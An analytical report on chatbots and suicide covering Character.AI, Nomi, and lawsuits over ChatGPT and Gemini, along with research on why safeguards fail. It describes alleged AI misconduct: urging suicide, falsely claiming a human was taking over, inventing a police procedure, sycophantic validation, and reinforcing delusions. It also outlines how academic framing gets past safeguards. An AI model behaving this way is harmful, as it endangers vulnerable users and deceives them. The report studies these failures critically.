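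- In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime and new age checks.

The last change, banning teens from talking to the chatbots, goes furthest because teens are the users the product was most accused of harming. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the decision to legal and regulatory pressure on the company. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, gave the company more credit in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, calling the decision the only time in 30 years of litigation he had seen a company take responsibility in this way.

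Teenagers can still make one-time stories and videos with the characters. In a suit filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that this is not a complete ban, and that the Stories feature lets minors set up romantic and explicit scenarios between characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that the suit is the first any state has brought over harm from a chatbot. Stories may well be unsuitable for a 13-year-old, but they give users much less opportunity to return to the same character for months and tell it how they feel, as Sewell and Juliana did.

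The ban also works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and it would not have protected Pierre, who was in his thirties.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits contributed, but its court filing also cited the high cost of developing this kind of entertainment. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property.

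The bankruptcy put the users' conversations up for sale along with the app. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. On December 2 the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million for the platform. The company denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said that adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, and that the new owner would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. A bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The promise about minors again depends on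 how well the company can identify them, since a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 and was never caught would have an adult's account.

### Why staying in character works against a safeguard

A user who writes to a character, such as a medieval queen, wants her to reply in character. Giving a helpline number breaks the illusion, and the people who rate replies or decide whether to keep their subscriptions may not like it. When Character.AI tightened its filters in late 2024, some users complained that the characters had lost their personality. The company therefore has a commercial reason to keep such interruptions rare.

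The model itself also makes a break from character unlikely. After a description of the queen and hundreds of messages in her voice, the model is likely to write another line in that voice. A crisis referral is very unlikely, and safety training has to outweigh all of that text to produce one. Even when the model responds to the danger, it tends to do so in character. Sewell's queen forbade him to hurt himself or leave her. That reply was natural as dialogue and might even have kept him from hurting himself for an evening, but it gave a suicidal boy a reason to live that depended on someone who did not exist.

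Fiction also makes the warning signs harder to detect, because characters in fantasy stories often talk about dying. When "Daenero" writes that he thinks of killing himself, a safety classifier has to distinguish a line in the story from a 14-year-old speaking for himself. Treating every such line as real would interrupt many scenes that are only fiction. That may be the better error for users under 18, since missing a real warning can end in a death, but a company that sells role-play will be reluctant to make it.

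Romance carries a more specific danger because a character has no body, so a user who falls in love with one can never meet it. If the user still longs to be with the character, the obvious next step in the story is a meeting in another world. Chai's Eliza wrote to Pierre about paradise, and Character.AI's Daenerys wrote to Sewell about home. This can happen without anyone at either company intending it, because many love stories end this way and a model trained on them will easily continue the pattern.

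A safeguard outside the character avoids some of these problems. A pop-up doesn't have to use the character's voice, and the software can pause the character while the user reads it. But if the conversation resumes below the notice, as in Chai's repair, the user sees a company's warning alongside a message from a character they love.

### Nomi and the charge of censorship

The makers of Nomi, another companion app, defended a very different approach. In February 2025, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old who had been talking to a Nomi character named Erin for five months. Nowatzki was not suicidal; he explored chatbots for a podcast and liked to see how far they would go. He steered the story so that another character killed Erin, kept talking to her after her death, and said he wanted to join her. Erin told him to kill himself and gave instructions.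 He later started again with a new character on the default settings, and it also encouraged him to kill himself and sent follow-up messages he hadn't asked for.

Nowatzki sent the first conversation to the company, Glimpse AI, and suggested that the app should at least show a helpline number. A representative replied that the company cared about suicide awareness but did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". The company later told Guo that simple word blocks and refusing all conversations on sensitive topics also have severe consequences. It preferred to teach the character to listen and to care about the user.

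There is a serious argument against restricting what companion bots can say. People confide in a companion partly because it doesn't panic, and someone who finally types that they want to die may take a canned refusal as one more rejection. Some students in the Replika survey credited their companion with stopping a suicide attempt, which a bot that changed the subject could hardly have done. Abrupt changes to a character can also hurt people. Vice reported that when Replika restricted erotic role-play, some users who depended on it had mental health crises. Adults are also entitled to read and write dark fiction.

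But all of this supports letting a character talk about suicide, not letting it tell the user to do it and explain how. Nowatzki had asked for a helpline number, which would still have let the character keep listening. "Censorship" is also the wrong word, because it treats the character as a speaker independent of Glimpse AI. The company trained the model and decided what the character should be like, including the caring disposition it described to Guo. A rule against instructions for suicide would be another such decision, so it would not silence anyone.

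The company also suggested that users might be manipulating the app into such replies. That fairly describes the story about Erin's death, which Nowatzki built deliberately, but it is a weaker explanation for his second attempt, which used a new character on the default settings. Pierre also talked about joining Eliza, and he was sincere. A user in real despair could produce the same conversation without trying to trick anyone.

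## Adult users: the Shamblin, Enneking, Carrier and Gavalas cases

A company that suspects a 14-year-old is suicidal can tell a parent, and few people would object. Adults are harder to help this way, because a 36-year-old man can keep his suicidal thoughts from his father, who has no general right to know what his son tells a doctor or a chatbot.

Companies also promise adults more freedom and privacy. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI wanted to treat its adult users like adults. If a user under 18 seemed suicidal, the company planned to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent. OpenAI did not introduce a comparable feature for adults, Trusted Contact, until 2026, and users have to switch it on. Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Alice Carrier and Jonathan Gavalas all died between July and October 2025. The first three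 used ChatGPT and Gavalas used Google's Gemini.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for three of the families, said in a Tech Justice Law press release that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to entangle users emotionally "regardless of age, gender, or background". Adults can become as attached to a chatbot as teenagers can. But they have a stronger claim to be left alone, and a safeguard that suits a child may intrude on an adult.

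### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin, from Texas, began using ChatGPT for homework. According to PolitiFact, his family said his chats about recipes and coursework turned into intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that he and ChatGPT eventually wrote "I love you" to each other. His parents say he had struggled with depression and isolation. He died on July 25, 2025, aged 23, shortly after graduating from Texas A&M University.

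CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of Shamblin's messages, so this case depends less than most on what the lawyers selected. *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, describes an hours-long conversation during which Shamblin drank and prepared to die. The title is one of ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT offered a crisis hotline number only after four and a half hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025).

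In Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT repeatedly asked him whether it was time yet and suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him after his death. They also allege that ChatGPT falsely told him it was handing the conversation to a human, a claim that McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) includes in its summary of the suit.

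Shamblin stated his intentions explicitly. ChatGPT could have given him the hotline number in its first reply, stopped approving of his plan and asked who could come to him. A human reviewer would also have had time to act, since the conversation had lasted more than four hours before the number appeared, and OpenAI's current target for Trusted Contact reviews is one hour.

The alcohol and the depression are reasons to doubt his judgment that night, though neither proves that he couldn't make decisions. In their petition to group the California cases, filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), his lawyers also mention "AI-related delusional disorder". The phrase is poor evidence about him because they apply it to all five deaths the petition covers, including Adam Raine's.

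OpenAI responded to the suits filed that November with a general statement, quoted in a LegalReader report on Jacob Irwin, a surviving plaintiff who sued on the same day. A spokesperson called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson also said OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards help.

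### Joshua Enneking

Enneking, from Florida, was 26 when he died in August 2025, though the petition also gives his age as 32 in one place, apparently by mistake. His mother, Karen, alleges that over several months ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him detailed practical information.

The most unusual allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* is that ChatGPT told Enneking the police would intervene only if his plans were imminent and specific. According to the complaint, he spent hours giving it such details on the day he died, but nobody came.

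OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, so if the lawyers describe the chat correctly, ChatGPT had made up a procedure. A language model can easily do this, because many services do alert the police in an emergency and the model is therefore likely to generate a sentence saying so. It has no reliable way to check that sentence against OpenAI's policy unless the company includes the policy in the model's training or instructions.

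The lawyers call his last messages a clear cry for help. His earlier question about the threshold could have been an attempt to learn what to leave out, but then he would presumably have left it out on the last day too. The full transcript might show whether he asked if anyone was on the way.

His lawyers also say that OpenAI had no human review system. That is too broad, because the company had a small team that reviewed threats to others. More damagingly for OpenAI, it had people who could do this work and had decided not to use them to send help to suicidal users. The company can defend that decision on privacy grounds, but those grounds don't justify telling Enneking something else.

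The lawyers mention no drinking or psychosis in their summary, so the evidence that his judgment was impaired is weaker than in the other cases. OpenAI's general statement about the November suits doesn't address the alleged promise.

### Alice Carrier

Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer who grew up in New Brunswick and lived in Montreal. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is unusually informative because it quotes many of ChatGPT's better replies as well as its worst.

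She began using ChatGPT in November 2023, asking about computers and game consoles. In March 2024 she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT suggested a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan, and when she wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to seek help right away. Her lawyers accept that its replies remained appropriate through 2024. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) summarises the claim as being that ChatGPT failed to advise her to seek help, but the complaint shows that it did so several times. The allegation that it backed down when she objected is better supported.

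On July 1, 2025, in the last days of her life, she told ChatGPT that she was having a breakdown and had wanted to attempt suicide the day before, after an argument with her partner. When it suggested a crisis line, she answered that those services call the police or hang up. ChatGPT then agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and said it would not push the idea that night.

Her objection was reasonable. A police visit can frighten someone in crisis, and some callers have bad experiences. A good clinician would acknowledge this and ask who else could be with her that evening. Her lawyers say that ChatGPT immediately abandoned its efforts to direct her to professional help. This overstates their own evidence, since ChatGPT also gave her a crisis number on the evening of July 1 and told her to reach out to someone. But it also kept inviting her to continue talking to it.

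ChatGPT told Carrier at one point that it would not help her die. But when she said that death was the only way to stop the pain, it replied that if it heard this from someone else, it would probably feel the same, that "maybe this is just the end". The complaint's introduction places her death hours after that message, while CFJC Today's *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death* (2026) reports that she was dead by the next day. The difference matters for causation, though both intervals are short.

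Alice's final conversation with ChatGPT, on the afternoon of July 2, was mostly about her partner. ChatGPT, which had only Alice's account, suggested that the partner might be seeing someone else. The partner was with her family. That day a friend had set out to visit Alice, found that her bus pass had expired and offered to take a taxi. Alice didn't want to inconvenience her friend and told her not to come. If Alice mentioned this in the chat, the most useful reply would have been to encourage her to let the friend come.

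Her lawyers count about 41 expressions of suicidal ideation between January 2024 and July 2025. Global News reports "more than a dozen" disclosures, possibly because it counted differently. Even a dozen were enough for OpenAI's systems to act on, and the lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored her suicidal thoughts.

When Alice was in high school, doctors diagnosed her with borderline personality disorder, which can bring intense and fast-changing emotions. The diagnosis doesn't show that she was incapable of making decisions, and she had finished college with honours and held a coding job. Her own report of a breakdown and the argument that set it off are more relevant.

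Kristie Carrier's lawyers also blame updates that made GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew one of them about a week after its release in April 2025, so that version alone can't explain the chatbot's replies in June and July. In August, a little over a month after her daughter's death, the company acknowledged "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. That general statement came before the suit and didn't address Carrier's specific allegations. Counselling suicide is a crime in Canada, but her claim is a civil one under California law.

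### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, thought he and Gemini were in love. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the alleged decline took seven weeks.

Joel Gavalas alleges that during that time Gemini convinced his son that it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had to lead a war to free it. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini allegedly described the father as a foreign intelligence asset. O'Brien (2026) reports that Gemini allegedly sent the son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. After the mission failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to die so that he could join it.

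When Gavalas said he was terrified of dying, Gemini told him he was choosing "to arrive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), which quotes The Guardian. He also worried about his family finding his body, according to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*. On his last morning he told Gemini that cars were driving slowly past and asked whether "they" were watching him. Court Watch, working from court records, reports that Gemini responded as though the threat were real and told him how to defend himself.

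These are strong signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Only a clinician who had examined him could have diagnosed it, but a layperson reading the messages would have worried. His father alleges that Gemini recorded the talk of violence and suicide without triggering any human review. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026) puts the number of safety flags in the complaint at 38. Google's logs could confirm that number and show who, if anyone, saw the flags.

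Google's spokesperson replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. As in the Raine case, the accusations and the company's account could both be accurate.

But the first part of Google's answer doesn't address Gavalas's alleged delusion. He knew that Gemini was an AI but believed it was conscious, loved him and needed rescuing, so reminding him that it was an AI contradicted very little of what he believed. He could even have taken a hotline message as interference from its captors. Gemini should have stopped the story, said plainly that there was no war and no life together after death, and stopped naming his family as enemies. Someone at Google should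 also have reviewed the account, particularly once the danger extended to strangers at an airport.

### The argument from adult autonomy

Adults can make grave decisions that other people think are wrong, such as refusing treatment that would save their lives. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law generally presumes that an adult has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Depression or a personality disorder does not automatically remove that capacity, and people with psychiatric diagnoses have good reason to resent being treated as though it did.

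Privacy has practical value too. Carrier distrusted crisis lines because she expected them to call the police. If chatbots called the police whenever an adult mentioned suicide, many users would stop mentioning it and lose the chance of a calming reply or a suggestion to call a friend. Police would also visit some people who had never planned to die, which could humiliate or endanger them.

The published cases also give a skewed picture of the harm privacy can do, because they are about people who died. There is no comparable record of adults who wrote equally dark messages, kept them private and recovered. Some may have recovered partly because they could speak freely. The Carrier suit seeks to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when a user discusses suicide methods or self-harm. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026) says the safeguards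 it seeks should apply by default. An automatic cutoff could leave someone alone at the worst moment, even someone who had written only to ask for help resisting the urge.

This is a good argument for caution about calling the police, but, like the defence of Nomi, it is a much weaker argument for a chatbot that approves of the decision. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleges such approval in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), citing ChatGPT's alleged reference to his "choice". Calling something a choice doesn't show that the person has understood it, or even settled on it.

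### Autonomy in these four records

The wish to die was often unstable. Carrier asked how to cope with suicidal thoughts more than a year before her death, and her last crisis followed an argument that she and her partner might have resolved within days. Gavalas was terrified. Enneking allegedly gave the details he had been told would bring the police. When someone wants to die and also wants to be stopped, respecting their wishes means choosing between the two. Treating hesitation as readiness favors the wish to die, which can't be reversed once the person acts on it.

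Shamblin's drinking was another, simpler reason to ask him to wait. A lawyer would be reluctant to let a client sign away a house after hours of drinking. The published accounts don't establish how drunk Shamblin was, and a person can be drunk and still speak coherently. But he would have been sober by the next day, so asking him to wait would have limited his freedom very little.

Informed consent requires a person to know the relevant facts and alternatives. Gavalas's case falls short of that standard most clearly. If he expected to join Gemini after death, he based his decision on a false belief about what death would do, and his father alleges that Gemini gave him that belief. Carrier allegedly faced a smaller falsehood, the suggestion that her partner was seeing someone else. She might have felt just as desperate without it, but it made her situation look worse than it was.

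Isolation is harder to weigh because adults are entitled to keep secrets. But it also deprives them of friends who could help, who may know that the last crisis passed in a week or may come to the door. Laura Reiley, the mother of Sophie Rottenberg, told NPR that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships with real people. Reiley can't know this, since Rottenberg might have told no one. But if a chatbot tells an isolated adult that it understands them better than other people do, it makes a friend less likely to be able to help.

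A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user may also strengthen the wish to die. Suppose someone writes "there is no way out" and the chatbot agrees. The user's next message may be more certain, and the chatbot's next reply builds on that certainty. After several weeks, the user's stated wish is partly a product of the replies, so the company can't defend them by saying that they respected the wish. Friends also influence each other, and nobody has shown how much of any of these four people's despair came from a chatbot. But a company that trains its product to please people has particular reason to distrust the product's agreement with a suicidal user.

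Enneking's case is the hardest to fit into the usual opposition between freedom and protection. There is little public evidence that he lacked capacity, so the autonomy argument should apply most strongly to him. Yet if he gave the details to bring help, respecting his wishes would have meant sending someone. ChatGPT allegedly gave him false information about the one decision he still seemed to be leaving open. If OpenAI was never going to send anyone, it owed him at least the truth and a phone number for someone who could act.

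A company can train a chatbot to withhold encouragement and practical help with suicide, and to be honest about whether a human is reading, without assessing anyone's capacity. These measures don't stop an adult from talking. Contacting someone against the user's will is a bigger step that needs stronger evidence, such as a plan for that night together with heavy drinking or delusions, and a trained person should make the decision. An expert at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health told NPR that someone with intent to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

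| Person and age | Product | Alleged failure | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT | Approved of his plans for hours while he drank, and gave a hotline number late | OpenAI was reviewing the filings and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people to help |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT | Told him that imminent, specific plans would bring the police, but nobody came when he gave them | The same general statement, which does not address the alleged promise |
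| Alice Carrier, 24 | ChatGPT | Backed away from a crisis referral when she objected, and validated her despair | A general acknowledgement of crisis cases, published before the suit |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini | Reinforced his delusions and presented death as a way to join it | Google said Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times |

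## Why the safeguards failed

ChatGPT gave Alice Carrier sound advice about suicidal thoughts in 2024 but, according to her mother's lawsuit, validated her despair the following summer. Adam Raine's chats show a similar mixture of good and bad replies. The good replies show that ChatGPT had safeguards, so any explanation has to cover why they worked only some of the time.

It is hard to tell from real transcripts why a safeguard failed, because too much changes at once: the conversation gets longer, the user's state gets worse, and the company updates the model. Researchers therefore use simulated users, often played by a second language model, and vary one thing at a time. This puts nobody at risk, but a simulated user may not write like a real one.

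### Long conversations

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company did not say how often this happened or how many messages it took.

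The safeguards probably failed because the model's input includes the whole conversation so far. By the two-hundredth message, hours of dark conversation can affect the chatbot's replies more than its training does, and any earlier lapse makes another more likely.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 virtual patients. Each patient had a history, a weak point and a plan for making the conversation gradually more serious. A judge model ended the conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a line, for example by promising that nothing could go wrong, acting as the patient's therapist or approving of self-harm. When the patients followed a fixed plan, the chatbots crossed a line in 87 percent of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted each message to weaknesses in the previous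 reply, the chatbots crossed a line at almost the same rate, but sooner, on average at turn 4.6.

These numbers are weaker evidence about suicide than they seem, because about half of the breaches were overconfident reassurance, such as telling an anxious person that they would definitely be fine, and approval of self-harm was much rarer. The total also doesn't prove that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. A chatbot with a constant 10 percent chance of a breach in every reply would commit at least one breach in about 88 percent of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

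Measuring the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation is more informative. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) did this for three open models on subjects other than suicide. Under persistent pressure, the share fell from 85–100 percent in the first reply to 15–44 percent after about 50 replies, even though the simulated user's messages had generally become milder.

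The nearest equivalent for mental health is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which reports 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with problems such as depression, mania or psychosis. A judge model scored each reply for concerning behaviour. The scores rose turn by turn, steeply for mania and psychosis and more gradually for depression. The simulated users were told to look for failures, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would meet them. The scoring is also imprecise. The judge model's ratings correlated only moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.49), although two clinicians rating the same reply agreed even less (0.41).

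Length can't be the whole explanation, because people also have very long conversations about computer code without the chatbot turning strange. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation inside three open models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes text, while it answered as its ordinary self and while it played a wide range of characters, from a consultant to a ghost. They then averaged the activations for each condition. The difference between the two averages gave them a scale for how close a model was, at any moment, to the helpful assistant its developers had trained.

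The models stayed close to their assistant persona on coding and other practical tasks but drifted away from it with emotionally vulnerable users. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. It no longer encouraged them when the researchers held its activations within the normal range.

This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and the harmful reply went away. But it comes from a single conversation with an open model, and outsiders can't run the same experiment on the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the lawsuits. If those models work in a similar way, their safety training is least secure in emotional conversations. A companion app would make this worse, since its system prompt moves the model away from the ordinary assistant before the user has written anything.

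### Sycophancy

Drift weakens the effect of a model's training, but sycophancy can come from the training itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning scores answers by combining several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on the weight of each signal.

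Suppose a user writes that nobody would miss them. Reply A agrees that everyone has let them down. Reply B says that this sounds very painful and asks whether they have told their sister. In this invented example, A scores 0.4 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.9 on user approval, while B scores 0.7 and 0.3. If approval makes up a tenth of the total score, B beats A by 0.66 to 0.45. If the company raises approval's share to half, without changing its safety rules, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.50, and training will produce more replies like A.

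OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

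Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard tests, users in a small trial liked the update, and no pre-launch check specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The trial had the same flaw as the buttons, because it recorded whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like agreement. Users press the buttons moments after reading a reply, and nobody asks them a month later whether it helped. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

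The model's behaviour got worse after the company changed the training, and the company then restored the old version. But the same update changed the use of memory and newer data, so the buttons may be only partly to blame. The update also can't account for Adam Raine's conversations, since he died two weeks before its release. His parents complain that GPT-4o was too agreeable long before that. OpenAI has conceded something close to this in a separate post, saying that in rare instances the model fell short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

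Agreement does more harm to some users than to others. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy users who wanted the same things from the chatbot, such as validation or help with something risky, and the replies to them scored as significantly less concerning. The risk was highest when an otherwise supportive reply fed the user's particular problem, a pattern the researchers call a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". For example, a person with depression who believes they are a burden may take sympathy as confirmation.

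Validation can still be appropriate. A therapist might well accept that a patient feels like a burden and then question whether the patient is one. A thumbs-up rating doesn't show whether a reply did both or only agreed with the user.

### A stated purpose

A nurse, a novelist and a person in danger can ask about suicide in almost the same words. A chatbot cannot check who is asking, so it is more likely to answer fully when the user gives a reason such as research or fiction. This is usually useful, because a nursing student should get more than a generic warning. The safeguard fails when the chatbot gives that reason more weight than everything else in the conversation, including the user's statement that they want to die.

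In 2025, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University in Boston showed that presenting a request as academic can get past a chatbot's safeguards. The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025) reports that one chatbot gave Schoene detailed information after she did this. The two researchers then tried similar conversations on several popular chatbots, and the approach often worked, even when the session had begun with a statement of intent to self-harm.

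The comparison is useful because the researchers sought the same information each time and changed only the reason they gave. It doesn't show how often the safeguards fail for ordinary users, most of whom aren't trying to get past them, but some people at risk do try. OpenAI says Adam Raine gave harmless reasons for his questions, while his parents allege that ChatGPT suggested one to him.

About a year later the researchers tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions, in hundreds of conversations. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that most of the models now resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. The safeguards were much weaker for other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use, and hiding the user's intent generally made failures more likely.

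This suggests that the companies did more to strengthen the safeguards for one subject than to solve the general problem of unverified reasons. That problem still matters for suicide prevention, because someone with an eating disorder or an addiction may also be suicidal and not have said so.

One remedy is to give a user's earlier disclosure of distress priority over a reason they later give for a request. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to do this, so a request that looks ordinary on its own can get a more careful answer after signs of distress. The drawback is for people whose distress and reason are both real. A novelist who mentions her own depression and then asks for help with a character's death may get a more guarded answer than a colleague who mentioned nothing. If she notices, she has a reason to hide her depression next time.

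### Risk spread over many messages

The software can only give priority to earlier disclosures if it connects them with the current message. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested how well chatbots do this. They wrote eight sequences of five messages in which a user moved from general distress to acute danger. They gave each sequence to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, which is made by the Chinese company ByteDance, for a total of 24 combinations of sequence and chatbot.

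The researchers presented every sequence in three ways. They counted it as a success if the chatbot recommended suitable help from other people before a deadline set by clinical experts, without making a serious safety error. They also wrote four sequences about severe distress with no suicidal content, to count false alarms.

| What the chatbot received | Suitable help in time | Suitable help by the third message | Replies with a false alarm |
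|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 7 of 60 |
| All the user's messages so far, gathered in one prompt | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 60 |
| An ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 11 of 60 |

Much like a chatbot that receives each message alone, a filter that scores single messages has to judge "I've sorted out my papers" without the four messages before it. The result for ordinary conversations is more troubling, because the chatbots had received every earlier message and still did only slightly better than with no history. Supplying the history is therefore not enough if the model gives it too little weight.

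The experiment doesn't establish why the gathered version worked so well. Its prompt included an instruction to consider all the information and left out the chatbot's own earlier replies, so either difference could have helped. Results also varied widely between products. ChatGPT did slightly better in ordinary conversations than with the gathered messages, while Doubao did far worse. The gathered version also produced the most false alarms, which offset some of its success.

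Human testers have found the same problem. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers at Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested four leading chatbots, mostly through teen accounts. The chatbots usually gave appropriate, though rather scripted, answers to clear statements about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, they overlooked signs scattered across several messages, a failure the testers call "missed breadcrumbs", or followed a minor detail and lost track of the main concern. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) cites work by Kalinich and colleagues which suggests that chatbots may also detect suicidal ideation less accurately as a conversation gets deeper.

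Separate chats make the problem harder, which is why OpenAI introduced its safety summaries. In the company's own tests across several conversations, its update raised the rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent, which supports the idea that missing context was part of the cause. But that is a relative gain, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 20 percent to 28 percent or from 50 percent to about 70 percent.

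Companies were slow to find these failures partly because of what they measured. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that most safety evaluations still grade single replies and so miss risk that builds gradually. A chatbot can get excellent results on such tests and still fail its users in their second month of use.

### Detection without action

Detecting that a user may be suicidal is of little use if the company doesn't act on it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, and Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's systems recorded his son's talk of suicide without triggering a human review. Besides showing the user a warning, a company could alert its own reviewers, a relative or friend, or the emergency services.

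According to OpenAI, none of these routes was fully available to suicidal users in August 2025, when parental controls and trusted contacts were still being planned. A flag could block a reply, but there was no established process for bringing in another person.

Privacy is a legitimate reason to hesitate before telling anyone about a user's suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that people expect privacy when they disclose something so stigmatised, but that preventing a suicide often requires sharing it.

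Doctors face the same conflict, and society has given them rules for handling it. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and professor at Brown University, says in Macau Daily Times' *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response* that he has a responsibility to intervene if he thinks a patient is at high risk of suicide, even if that means temporarily restricting the patient's liberty. FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* notes that chatbots have no such obligation. Doctors also know who their patients are and can question them, while a chatbot company may have only an email address and some messages, and can't easily tell whether the person is alone.

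False alarms are the other reason. The detector in the earlier example had invented error rates. It caught 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. In a million people, 1,500 of them at risk, it correctly flagged 1,350 and wrongly flagged about 9,985, so only about 12 percent of its flags were right. With 800 million users, it would flag about nine million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, the company would need almost 19,000 full-time reviewers.

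A stricter setting would reduce the workload but miss more people. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the detector catches 60 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. Per million users, it would produce 900 correct flags and about 500 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the flags would be right, but the detector would miss 600 people instead of 150.

Whether 12 percent is good enough depends on the action that follows a flag. At that rate there are about 7.4 false flags for each correct one, so an action is worthwhile only if it does at least 7.4 times as much good for a person in danger as harm to someone flagged by mistake. A banner with a helpline number easily meets that standard, because a mistaken one causes only brief irritation. Private review by a trained reviewer probably does too, though it costs money and takes away some privacy. A police visit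 may not, since it can frighten or endanger people who were never at risk.

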